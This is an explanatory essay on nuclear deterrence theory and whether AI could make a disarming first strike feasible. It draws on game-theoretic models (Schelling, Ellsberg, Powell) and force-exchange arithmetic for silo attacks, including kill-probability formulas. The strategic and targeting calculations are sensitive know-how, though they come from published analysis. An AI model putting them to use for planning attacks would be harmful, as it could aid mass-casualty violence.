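# Nuclear strategy as a game, and whether AI could give a first-strike advantage

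## What a disarming first strike is and what AI is said to change

Nuclear strategy is the study of how states threaten, use and avoid using nuclear weapons. Since the 1950s it has drawn heavily on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. The central idea of nuclear strategy is deterrence, in which a state dissuades an opponent from some action, up to and including a nuclear attack, by convincing the opponent that it would fail or lose more than it gained. In recent years, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether a very capable AI system could break deterrence between nuclear powers by finding an attack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate.

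Deterrence rests on the prospect of retaliation. During the Cold War, as Goldstein and Salib recall in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), a superpower that attacked the other could expect to be destroyed in return. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. It depends less on the size of an arsenal than on its survivability, the likelihood that the force remains usable after an attack on it. A state with 50 warheads on submarines that nobody can find would have a better deterrent than a state with 1,000 warheads at two airfields open to surprise attack. When two rivals both have a secure second strike, their situation is usually called mutual assured destruction.

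How much power a state would gain from a large lead in AI depends partly on whether nuclear deterrence survives. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed this in March 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Winter-Levy reckons that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States also has stronger conventional forces, but there are firm limits to what it can make Russia do, because when Russia cares enough about an issue, it can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war. A state with a large lead in AI will face similar limits if deterrence survives, but very little would stop it from dominating its rivals if AI removes deterrence.

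Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A disarming first strike is the extreme case, a first attack that leaves the opponent unable to retaliate. Much of the literature calls it a "splendid first strike". Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that such an attack could begin and end a great-power war within hours, because the defender would face the attacker's remaining weapons with nothing to threaten in return.

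Damage limitation is the more modest aim of reducing the retaliation one would suffer without expecting to prevent all of it. Suppose a strike destroys 95 per cent of a hypothetical state's 300 warheads. Fifteen survive, enough to ruin fifteen cities. The dominant view among academics, according to Winter-Levy, is that the attacker has gained nothing worth having. The view that has long guided US policy is that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that forces that can bring about the smaller loss are worth building. Calculation can't settle this disagreement, because how much damage a country would accept is a political judgement. The claim that "AI could make a first strike work" can therefore mean that fifteen warheads would survive or that none would, and the second meaning requires far stronger evidence.

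### Why states split their nuclear forces

Governments protect their ability to retaliate by basing nuclear weapons in several ways, each with different weaknesses. A silo, which is a hardened underground launch tube, is in a fixed location that an enemy knows, but destroying it takes almost a direct hit. Pimpale notes that silo-based missiles also react fastest and have the communications that are hardest to disrupt. A missile submarine is vulnerable once found, but hardly anybody can find one in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and it may carry as many as 200 warheads. Mobile launchers, which are large trucks carrying a missile, are easy to destroy but hard to locate for long enough to hit. Bombers are exposed on the runway, but they can take off at the first sign of trouble. Unlike missiles, they can also be called back after launch, so a government can send them up before deciding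 whether to use them.

Few states use every option. The United States has land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, but no road-mobile launchers. Winter-Levy says this is because Americans would not put up with nuclear missiles being driven past their houses. Russia and China have road-mobile launchers, and Britain relies on submarines alone.

Because the force is split, an attacker needs both warheads accurate enough to destroy silos and a way to locate submarines, and progress on one doesn't help with the other. The attacker also has to strike every part of the force at nearly the same time, since an attack on one part would warn the rest. Some states plan for launch on warning, which means launching in response to sensor evidence of an attack, before the attacking warheads land. Against such a state, even perfectly aimed warheads may hit empty silos.

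### Three ways to defeat retaliation

Lalwani lists three ways a state could take away a rival's second strike: destroy the weapons, disable the system that would order their use, or intercept what the rival launches.

A splendid first strike, in the strict sense, destroys the enemy's nuclear weapons. The attacker must locate every submarine and mobile launcher and have enough accurate weapons to hit them all, as well as the silos and airfields. A single submarine that escapes could carry enough warheads to make the strike pointless.

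Disabling the command system means attacking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that detect attacks, support decisions and carry launch orders. Lalwani counts more than 150 such systems in the United States, including infrared satellites that watch for the heat of a launch, ground radars, airborne command posts and buried bunkers. Winter-Levy regards cyberattack as the most plausible way for AI to help with such an attack. An AI-assisted intrusion might blind warning systems or hold up orders, and the delay could give an attacker time to hunt for launchers. But he says the attacker cannot test its malware on the real network, because a detected test might look like the start of a war. It must instead practise on a replica of a network whose design is secret.

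Cutting the leader off from the forces may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and the letter may instruct him to fire. The Soviet Union built a system named Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", for a similar purpose. According to Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, most accounts agree that it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, but experts disagree about how it functioned and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. An attacker planning to win by silencing the leadership would need to know which account is right.

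Interception comes last. A defence against a large attack has to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at twenty times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and destroy the warheads, all in under half an hour. Decoys usually cost less than the interceptors they waste. Winter-Levy cites a figure of about $3.5 trillion over twenty years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly could not stop Russia's. Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. The political scientist James Fearon suggests, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that a state facing a perfect shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

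These three routes reinforce one another. An attacker with some missile defence does not have to destroy every launcher, and one that can delay the order to retaliate has more time to find them. Partial success in all three might therefore be enough, even if AI cannot perfect any one of them. But combining them requires more systems to work on the same day, and these systems have never been used together in a real attack.

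### What AI is supposed to add

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a divided field. Some take the danger seriously. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI might expose submarines and mobile launchers or make missile defence work, and Pimpale argues that automated engineering could make the necessary satellites, drones and interceptors cheap for the leading state. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that if AI could reliably find hidden forces, it would erode confidence in retaliation and increase the incentive to strike first. Others are doubtful. Fearon thinks mutual vulnerability is extremely hard to escape and agrees with Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, who argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence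 Under Uncertainty* that AI is unlikely to make a splendid first strike possible. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold in most circumstances, but think very fast AI progress could create dangerous periods. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that AI may help states hide their forces as much as it helps their rivals find them.

Most of this concerns sensors and hardware. A more ambitious idea is that AI could act as a strategist, working through an opponent's possible replies to find a plan that leaves no good one. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives a general version based on the planning horizon, which it defines as the number of successive decisions over which a system can still reliably judge consequences. Some moves look attractive but turn out badly several decisions later, so a side that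 can see that far ahead can set traps that an opponent with a shorter horizon cannot avoid. The paper's standard example comes from logistics, and whether the idea applies to nuclear war is a separate question.

An AI system that plans this way needs a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of actions so that the system can compare plans without carrying them out. A chess program has an exact one from the start, because the rules fix what every move does to the board. For a nuclear confrontation, people would have to build the model, or a machine would have to learn it from whatever data exist.

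### Chess, poker and a crisis

Two terms from game theory help explain where nuclear strategy differs from chess. In a game of perfect information, every player sees every earlier move and so knows the whole current position. In a game of complete information, every player knows the rules and everyone's payoffs, meaning how much each outcome is worth to each player. A game can have either property without the other.

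Chess has both complete and perfect information. In poker, everyone knows the rules and knows that the others want the chips, so information is complete, but it isn't perfect because some of the cards are face down. Two people haggling over a carpet have perfect but incomplete information, since each hears every offer but doesn't know the other's limit.

In a crisis between two nuclear states, A and B, each side has imperfect and incomplete information. A's information is imperfect because it does not know where B's submarines are or whether B moved its launchers last night. It is incomplete because A does not know how much B's leaders care about the disputed territory, or whether they would order retaliation that could no longer save their country. A may even be unsure of the rules, if B has a system like Perimeter and has kept it secret.

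Poker players can calculate the odds on hidden cards because they know what is in the deck. In Texas hold'em, a player who has seen only her own two cards knows that an opponent holds one of 1,225 possible pairs, all equally likely before the betting starts. Game theorists often treat unknown payoffs in the same way, by assuming that each side's "type", say resolute or cautious, is drawn at random with stated odds. This makes the mathematics tractable, but someone still has to supply the odds. The odds that leaders like B's would retaliate after losing most of their forces can't be estimated from past cases, because no nuclear-armed state has ever been in that position.

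More computing power helps with the part of the problem that resembles chess, the search through moves and replies. It does not by itself reveal hidden information. Fearon gives the example of a general who picks his line of attack by tossing a coin in private. An opposing machine, however intelligent, cannot determine his choice before the order goes out, because it has no information about how the coin landed.

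The claim that AI could open the way to a disarming strike therefore contains four separate questions.

1. Can anyone write the contest as a game? That means stating who the players are, what each can do and when, what each knows at that moment, and how each values the results.
2. Can a machine compute the outcome? Exact rules do not guarantee this. Nobody has worked out the result of perfect play in chess, although programs play it far better than any human. Counting the warheads that survive an attack is a much smaller calculation, and predicting a whole war is a much larger one.
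3. Can the attacker know the inputs? The calculation needs the positions of hidden forces, the reliability of weapons on both sides, and the standing orders of people who take great care to keep them secret.
4. Would anyone act on the answer? Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of a rival's weapons are. The president would have to believe it, and then stake the country on it.

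AI could raise the danger of war even if it doesn't meet every condition for a reliable disarming strike, because leaders act on what they believe. Rendall and colleagues observe that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, might make states quick to launch in a crisis. If B's government became convinced that A had used AI to find a workable plan for a disarming strike, it might give officers in the field authority to launch, or it might fire first, whether or not the plan would have worked.

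## A nuclear confrontation written as a game

The simplest game model of a nuclear confrontation has two hypothetical states, A and B. A moves first, and either waits or launches a strike meant to disarm B. If A waits, peace continues. If A strikes, chance determines whether the strike works, and if it fails, B chooses whether to retaliate.

Each ending has a payoff for each player, written as a number. For A, let S be the value of peace, W the value of a strike that works and L the value of a strike that fails and brings retaliation. Let p be the probability that the strike disarms B. If B always retaliates when it can, the tree looks like this:

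```
A waits ------------------------------------> peace            A gets S
A strikes --- B disarmed (chance p) --------> no retaliation   A gets W
          \-- B not disarmed (chance 1-p) --> retaliation      A gets L
```

In this version, A knows p but not the chance outcome, and B knows about the attack when it chooses.

### The odds an attacker needs

Game theorists solve a tree like this from the end backwards, because a player choosing now has to work out what the other will do next. Suppose B's forces are certain to survive an attack, so that p is zero, and B's leaders would then prefer retaliating to doing nothing, if only slightly. A can foresee this, so it compares the devastation that would follow a strike (L) with the peace it gets by waiting (S), and it waits. It would do the same with a larger arsenal, as long as B's forces still survived.

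The argument depends entirely on B's last choice. If B's leaders would see no point in killing millions of people after losing their own country, the same method shows that A's best choice is to attack. A sealed letter in a British submarine, or a system like Perimeter, matters because it may settle B's choice before the war starts.

Now suppose the strike might work. A's average payoff from striking is pW + (1 − p)L, and striking beats waiting when

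pW + (1 − p)L > S.

Rearranging gives the lowest probability of success at which A has a reason to attack:

p* = (S − L)/(W − L).

If peace is worth 0, a successful strike 1 and a failed one −100, the threshold p* is 100/101, or about 0.990. It would fall to about 0.909 if success were worth ten times as much, and rise to about 0.999 if retaliation were ten times as bad.

That probability covers the whole operation, including every submarine and every launcher, and must be estimated separately. The tree also has only one outcome for failure, whether one warhead survives or fifty. To represent an attacker who wants to limit damage, it would need more endings, each with its own payoff and probability. Such an attacker might accept worse odds of complete success.

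### Fear of being struck first

So far, waiting has been safe for A. Suppose instead that A believes there is a 10 per cent chance that B will strike first if A waits. A's payoff from B's full first strike would be −120, compared with −100 if A's own attack failed and B retaliated with its remaining weapons. The expected payoff of waiting is now 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−120) = −12. Replacing S with −12 lowers the threshold to 88/101, or about 0.871, even though A's weapons have not improved.

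| Chance that B strikes if A waits | Chance of success at which A does better by striking |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.990 |
| 10% | 0.871 |
| 30% | 0.634 |
| 50% | 0.396 |
| 80% | 0.040 |

If the chance that B will strike first is above about 83 per cent, A would do better to strike even with no chance of disarming B, because a certain loss of 100 is better than a very likely loss of 120.

John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory, assumed a case beyond the last row of this table. According to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*, he was certain that the United States and the Soviet Union would fight a nuclear war, so he recommended that the United States attack first. In 1950 he reportedly answered talk of bombing the Russians tomorrow by asking why not today, and at one o'clock rather than five. This is a case for preventive war, which means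 starting a war now to avoid a worse one later. The conclusion is hard to resist if war is certain and waiting makes it worse. But the Cold War ended without that war, which shows that von Neumann had no grounds for certainty, though not that the danger was small. A state that expected its rival to be capable of an AI-assisted disarming strike within two years could persuade itself to attack first for the same reasons.

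B can do the same arithmetic as A, so each side's fear might increase the other's. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one (Schelling, 1980). Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and the other may be thinking the same.

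Schelling wanted to know whether two rational players could get caught in such a spiral, and in his first model they couldn't. He set peace at 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5 and a simultaneous attack at 0. He also gave each side a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, whether through irrationality, a misjudged payoff or an accident. When that chance is 0.2 on both sides, a player who expects the other to try to keep the peace gets 0.64 on average by doing the same and 0.4 by attacking, so both hold back. At 0.8 on both sides the figures are 0.04 and 0.1, and both attack. The switch comes at 0.5. Worrying about the other side's worries adds nothing above or below that point, because the basic chance of a mistaken attack already determines whether the players attack.

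A spiral does appear once the players depend on imperfect warning systems. A radar operator may mistake an attacking bomber for a seagull, or a seagull for a bomber, and with a given system, guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. A government that becomes more afraid will act on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival good reason to act on weaker evidence too. Depending on the numbers in the model, this process either levels off or keeps escalating. Schelling showed that if two equally trustworthy sides had to have identical warning systems, they would be safest with none. He also saw that agreements of this kind would be hard to enforce, since neither side can observe how long the other will wait for better evidence. In this model, even a rumour that A can find B's launchers could give B a reason to launch on weaker evidence,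 which would make A less safe.

### How much fear is too much

The table also works from right to left. Given A's chance of success, it shows how much fear would tip A into attacking. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, named this quantity the critical risk. Daniel Ellsberg was then an economist at the RAND Corporation, and he did not claim to be writing down a full game. He set an American and a Soviet decision side by side, each a choice between striking and waiting. Each side had a payoff for no war, one for striking first and one for striking second, together with an estimate of how likely the other was to attack. The payoff for striking first stayed the same whether or not the opponent was about to strike. The critical risk is then

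(no war − strike first)/(no war − strike second).

Suppose A has a 50 per cent chance of disarming B. Striking first is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5, and the critical risk is 49.5/120, or about 41 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of success, striking first is worth −9.1 and the critical risk falls to about 7.6 per cent. An AI system that raised A's chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent would still leave A well short of the 99 per cent it needs for an unprovoked attack, but in a crisis A would strike at a much lower fear of being attacked.

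Ellsberg concluded that a state should keep its opponent's critical risk high by making its own weapons hard to destroy, without making them much better at striking first. Submarines, bombers kept in the air and hardened or mobile missiles all do this. His example of a bad purchase was unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would slightly increase the damage a Soviet attacker could expect, but Soviet forces could destroy them without warning, and they would make an American first strike much more effective, so the critical risk would fall on both sides. An AI system that finds an opponent's launchers but does nothing to protect its owner's is open to the same criticism. Ellsberg noted that deterrence can also weaken without any change in weapons, if a government is losing a limited war or facing an uprising at home and peace no longer looks worth much.

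Analysts at RAND later turned this kind of comparison into a way of assessing whole arsenals. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines first-strike stability between two superpowers as a condition in which neither thinks a crisis would give the other a motive to attack first. They consider this more demanding than deterrence, because a country with no wish to attack may still be seen by its rival as tempted to do so. Their measure compares how badly a country would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike, so it assumes that leaders make this comparison. They found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time, but warned that reducing the number of weapons might make the balance less stable, because the types of weapon and their basing mattered more than the totals.

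Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, applied the method to missile defence. They judged that stability was robust at the time, but that a nationwide defence built to compete with the other side's missiles would generally erode it. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, so it is most useful to the side that strikes first. They thought a limited defence against accidental launches or a third country's missiles might avoid this problem, but the first phase of the planned American system appeared too large for that.

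The political scientist Robert Powell argued that an advantage in striking first is not always dangerous, although these measures may suggest that it is. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell 1989) examines games in which striking first brings an advantage but nobody ever does it. Powell identified four conditions that together guarantee this result, and argued that a first-strike advantage is only one of several interacting factors. *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell 2009) extends the analysis to more than two powers. With M nuclear superpowers, a crisis is completely stable if each would strike first only if it thought the chance of war was greater than (M − 1)/M. This threshold is one half for two powers and two thirds for three.

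Roughly, the fraction arises because only one state can go first. Two states therefore can't both be right that the other is more likely than not to do so, and at least one will hold back. The other then has nothing to fear and holds back as well. With three states, the same reasoning gives two thirds. This reasoning holds only if each state's beliefs match what the others would really do, and in a crisis they may not.

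### Bargaining with risk

Nuclear states also use their weapons to bargain. But if both sides have a secure second strike, launching an all-out attack would be suicidal, so nobody should believe a threat to do it. Schelling's solution was the threat that leaves something to chance. A government can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war deliberately, but it can take steps, such as putting forces on alert or fighting a limited war, that raise the risk of one starting without anyone choosing it. The risk is real because, as Schelling observes, no government can settle in advance what it will do in every contingency.

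Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, treats such a crisis as an auction in which states bid with risk instead of money. The danger of disaster rises for as long as the crisis lasts, and the state willing to hold out longer wins. Both states, however, run the risk that has built up by the time the loser quits. A state's resolve, R, is the greatest risk it would run if it could be sure of prevailing:

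R = (w + s)/(w + d),

where w is the value of prevailing, s the cost of backing down and d the cost of disaster. If prevailing is worth 10, backing down costs 10 and disaster costs 190, then R is 20/200, or 10 per cent.

If both sides know which is more resolute, there is no crisis. The weaker side gives way at the start because it can't win the auction and would share the risk if it tried. Crises come from uncertainty about who is more resolute, and in Powell's model they are most dangerous when that uncertainty is greatest. Even then, states stop well short of the most risk they would accept. In one of his examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other would accept a risk of at most 10 per cent, and a state that would itself accept 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent.

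Other assumptions about the bargaining lead to different results. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, modelled a crisis as a sequence of moves by states with incomplete information. His *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) covers the case where each side is uncertain of the other's resolve. In that model, the more resolute state did not always prevail, and greater resolve could even make a state less likely to prevail. If a machine based its advice on one of these models, the advice would depend on which model its designers had chosen.

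In the auction model, limiting the damage a state would suffer can make a nuclear attack on it more likely. Suppose an AI-assisted defence cut the loss from disaster in the example from 190 to 90. R would double to 20 per cent, and the better-protected state could push harder. Powell thought that American missile defence, unless it were extremely effective, would probably increase both the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States and the risk of weapons getting through. This could happen even if the United States did not overrate its defence, because it could use the added protection to push harder.

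Real crises differ in which of these dangers matters more. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sorts crises by the incentive to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. Ellsberg's critical risk describes the incentive, and Powell's auction describes the loss of control. An AI system that made A's strike more effective and shortened the time for decisions would increase both the incentive to strike first and the danger of losing control.

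### Why an equilibrium is not a winning plan

Game theorists usually solve a game by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player does the best it can given what the others are doing. An equilibrium can be terrible for everybody. In Schelling's model, when the chance of irrational attack is 0.8 on each side, both players attack and get nothing, although they would have done slightly better if both had held back.

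A game can also have several equilibria. Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, has three. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and they differ only in which driver swerves. In the third, both drivers decide at random whether to swerve. A simple crisis game in the lecture notes *Subgame Perfection* also has three equilibria when neither side can see the other's move. A computer can find all three, but the mathematics alone does not determine which one the players will end up in.

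Skill also can't produce a victory that the game doesn't allow. In noughts and crosses, a player who makes no mistakes can always avoid losing, so even a supercomputer can't beat a careful child. In the game between A and B, if the strike has a 60 per cent chance of success and waiting is safe, the best move is to wait, and a better or faster algorithm wouldn't change that. To make attack the better choice, AI would have to change an input to the calculation, for instance by finding submarines (which raises p) or intercepting missiles (which reduces the damage). It might also find a move that the analyst had left out.

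Better play helps against an opponent who makes mistakes, which is the strength of OpenAI's argument about planning horizons. Over years of building weapons and manoeuvring in crises, A might lead B into basing its forces badly, and a game tree that starts on the day of the attack leaves those years out. But B needs hardly any foresight to protect itself in the small game. It only has to keep some weapons out of reach and be willing to use them, and it can give the order long before the crisis. A has to exploit mistakes in how B hides and commands its forces, which gives it far fewer opportunities than a general advantage in strategy would suggest.

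### Do the numbers mean anything?

Many people object that nobody can measure how bad a nuclear war would be on a scale where victory counts as 1, and game theorists agree that the numbers are subjective. Ellsberg used a kind of payoff, devised by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, that represents a person's preferences among gambles. If peace is 0 and success is 1, setting L at −100 means that a leader would be indifferent between peace and a gamble with 100 chances in 101 of success. The threshold of 0.990 therefore restates an assumption about the leader's preferences and is not a finding about nuclear war.

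The calculation is still useful for working out what else those preferences imply. A leader who would demand 99 per cent certainty in calm times should, to be consistent, accept 87 per cent when there is a one-in-ten chance of being attacked. Making retaliation ten times worse moved the threshold by less than one percentage point, while a 10 per cent chance of attack lowered it by about twelve. Misjudging B's intentions could therefore do more harm than a large error in valuing the damage.

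Ellsberg responded to the complaint that such models are too simple by arguing that policymakers who reject them rely on cruder models that they never write down. Anyone who recommends a weapon because it "strengthens deterrence" is already estimating payoffs, often only one of the eight quantities in his scheme. He described the framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions" and said it could not provide answers. This is a fair defence of using the model to criticise a plan, but it does not justify feeding in estimates and acting on the result.

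Critics also say that leaders don't maximise anything. Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, objects to the idea of reason behind the models. On her account, Cold War strategists reduced rationality to following rules, which a machine can do without understanding what the rules are for. She adds that RAND's staff had lost faith in game theory by the 1960s because it had not produced a science of warfare. In her view, game theory also favours preparing to fight and win a nuclear war over keeping weapons only for retaliation.

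The theorists had allowed for some of this. Schelling's model includes a chance of irrational attack from the start. Ellsberg listed impulsive behaviour, poor coordination and unauthorised action by subordinates among the reasons why deterrence might fail, and wanted a wide margin between the payoffs for waiting and striking so that small errors would not be fatal. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, tried to model how people decide rather than how an ideal calculator would. Powell points out that rationality does not guarantee safety, since perfectly rational states in his auction sometimes blunder into nuclear war. None of this work establishes how likely an irrational attack is. Schelling assumed a value of 0.2 or 0.8, and his results depended on that choice.

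The charge that game theory leads to war-fighting is weaker, because people using the same mathematics have arrived at opposite policies. Von Neumann wanted to attack at once. Schelling argued that the United States should be glad if Soviet missile submarines were impossible to find, since a government that doesn't fear for its deterrent has less reason to shoot first. He wrote that the US Navy had to keep looking for a way to detect missile submarines in case the Soviet Union found one, but that Americans should perhaps hope the Navy would fail.

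## Calculating what would survive a first strike

The game between A and B treated p, the probability that a strike disarms B, as a known number. Analysts estimate it with a force-exchange model, a calculation of how many weapons survive an attack and how many then reach the attacker. The model takes B's weapons through the war in order. It starts with B's launchers, works out how many the attack destroys and how many of the surviving crews receive an order to fire, and then removes the warheads that A's defences stop. If B has N launchers with m warheads each, the average number of warheads that reach A is

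N × (1 − k) × c × m × (1 − i).

Here k is the probability that the attack destroys a given launcher, c is the probability that a surviving launcher receives a valid order and fires, and i is the share of B's warheads that A intercepts. k does not apply to a launcher that fires on warning, because its missile leaves before A's warheads land.

### One warhead against one silo

Much of the published work is about k, and in particular about silos, whose positions are known. The calculation for a single warhead needs two distances. The lethal radius (LR) is how close the warhead must explode to destroy the target, and it depends on the power of the explosion and the strength of the silo. The circular error probable (CEP) is a measure of accuracy. If A fired many warheads at the same point, half of them would land within one CEP of the average point of impact. The standard formula for the single-shot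 kill probability is

SSPK = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²).

The formula assumes that misses follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, centred on the target and spread equally in every direction. Washburn (2002) justifies the normal distribution in *Notes on Firing Theory* by pointing out that a miss is usually the sum of several more or less independent errors, and such sums tend towards that shape. He calls it a natural benchmark and does not claim that every weapon's misses follow it.

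Suppose the lethal radius is 200 metres. A warhead with a CEP of 200 metres has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo. Halving the CEP to 100 metres raises the chance to about 94 per cent. Accuracy is therefore critical in an attack on a silo, though it hardly matters in an attack on a city.

If one missile in ten also fails to work, the 94 per cent kill probability falls to 84 per cent, and even perfect accuracy would raise it only to 90. Sending a second warhead on a different missile helps a great deal, because the silo then survives only if both warheads fail. With perfect accuracy and 90 per cent reliability, one warhead gives a kill probability of 0.9, two give 0.99, three give 0.999 and four give 0.9999, as long as the failures are independent.

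### Three survivors on average

Suppose B has 300 launchers, A knows where all of them are, and A's attack destroys each with probability 0.99. On average, three launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, so the attack fails to disarm B about 95 per cent of the time.

To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying every launcher, A needs a kill probability of about 0.9997 for each one. Three warheads per launcher would give a kill probability of 0.999, and so only a 74 per cent chance of destroying them all. Four per launcher would raise that chance to 97 per cent but require 1,200 warheads. A leader who insisted on the 99 per cent threshold from the earlier game could accept only about one chance in 30,000 of failing to destroy each launcher.

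In the earlier example, the attack destroys each launcher with probability 0.99. If each launcher carries four warheads and every survivor fires, an average of 12 warheads reach A. A defence that stops each warhead with probability 0.8, independently of the others, reduces the average to 2.4. But the chance that nothing arrives rises only from 4.9 to about 17 per cent, because the defence has to stop all four warheads from every surviving launcher. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the defence would have to stop just over 99 per cent of warheads.

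Supporters of damage limitation and of mutual assured destruction disagree about which of these results matters. Supporters of damage limitation look at the average, since cutting it from 12 warheads to 2.4 could save millions of lives if war came anyway. Their critics look at the 83 per cent chance of losing at least one city and say that no government would start a war at that risk. Both sides read the calculation correctly, because the defence in this example would be worth having once a war had begun but would be a poor reason to start one.

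The critics add that the calculation leaves out B's response before the war. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, American specialists in nuclear policy, argued in 2016 that the United States should not try to escape mutual vulnerability with China, partly because the attempt would increase the pressure to escalate in a crisis. Their objection would apply even if the model's numbers were correct.

### Errors that every warhead shares

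Multiplying 0.99 by itself 300 times is valid only if each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose A sends four warheads at each launcher and expects a 97 per cent chance of destroying them all. But there is a 10 per cent chance that A has made a mistake affecting the whole attack, such as misjudging the strength of B's silos, which would reduce its chance of destroying each launcher to 90 per cent. The chance of leaving no survivors then falls to about 87 per cent. Doubling the attack to 2,400 warheads would raise it only to about 90 per cent.

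The four-warhead attack leaves about three survivors on average, as in the first example. But here A's attack nearly always leaves none if its estimate is right, and leaves about thirty if it is wrong. A leader deciding whether to strike would want to know about this difference, which the average doesn't show.

This problem was central to an argument over American missile silos in the 1970s and 1980s. The Soviet Union had built accurate missiles carrying several warheads each, and American officials feared that a fraction of them could destroy most of the US land-based force. John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin objected in *Strategic Vulnerability* (1976) that it is cautious for a defender to assume the enemy's missiles will work well, but it may be reckless for an attacker to assume the same about its own.

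*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) examines the problem from the attacker's side, using a Soviet attack on 1,000 American silos with two warheads aimed at each. Assuming every missile worked, it estimated that one warhead had a 63 per cent chance of destroying its silo and two had an 86 per cent chance. If missiles worked only 75 per cent of the time, the two-warhead figure fell to 72 per cent, close to the one the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were using.

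They then considered bias, the distance between the target and the average point of impact. The standard formula sets it at zero. But if a map places one silo 20 metres too far south, it probably misplaces the neighbouring silos in the same way, and winds over a missile field push all the incoming warheads in the same direction. When errors are independent, the result of an attack by 2,000 warheads is very predictable, like the total of 2,000 dice rolls. A shared error makes the result less predictable because it affects every warhead at once. The New York Review of Books also discussed the "bias factor" and noted that the test results behind accuracy claims were among the government's most closely guarded secrets.

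Radiation, wind and debris from the first explosions can also destroy later warheads or throw them off course, an effect called "fratricide". In Bunn and Tsipis's calculation, the share of silos destroyed falls as follows.

| Assumptions, each row adding to the one above | No bias | Bias of about 280 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Every missile works | 86% | 63% |
| 75 per cent of missiles work | 72% | 50% |
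| Light fratricide | 65% | 45% |
| Accuracy, reliability, explosive power and silo strength all turn out badly for the attacker | 45% | 31% |

The last row assumes that everything goes wrong at once, which Bunn and Tsipis accepted was unlikely. But their allowances were modest, and the original estimates rested on little evidence. A new American missile typically had 25 to 30 flight tests early in its deployment. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres, although many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000. Nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that the attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 per cent of the silo-based force, and called it "grotesquely misleading" to quote a more exact figure.

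They did not think this would protect the silos for ever. If the Soviet Union doubled the accuracy of its missiles, the attack would destroy more than 80 per cent of the silos even with some fratricide and some bad luck, because a warhead twice as accurate as it needs to be can tolerate errors of 10 or 20 per cent. AI might therefore help an attacker by improving guidance until the errors mattered less, even though the uncertainty would remain. It could also help engineers correct measurable biases. It would have less data for estimating the strength of a rival's silo doors, because neither side has test data from a real attack.

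Sienkiewicz, a Harvard analyst writing on uncertainty in strategic analysis, argued that analysts have to make assumptions about unknowns to get any answer, but that a political leader considering using nuclear weapons cannot necessarily make the same assumptions.

### Lieber and Press, and the return of the calculation

Accuracy did improve, and the Soviet arsenal shrank after 1991. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press used the standard methods and public estimates to model an American surprise attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces. They assumed that Russia was at its normal peacetime alert, with most of its submarines in port and most of its mobile launchers in their garrisons, and that it did not launch in time. They found that the attack would have a good chance of destroying the entire force. The result held when they assumed that the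 American weapons were somewhat less accurate or less reliable, or that the silos were stronger.

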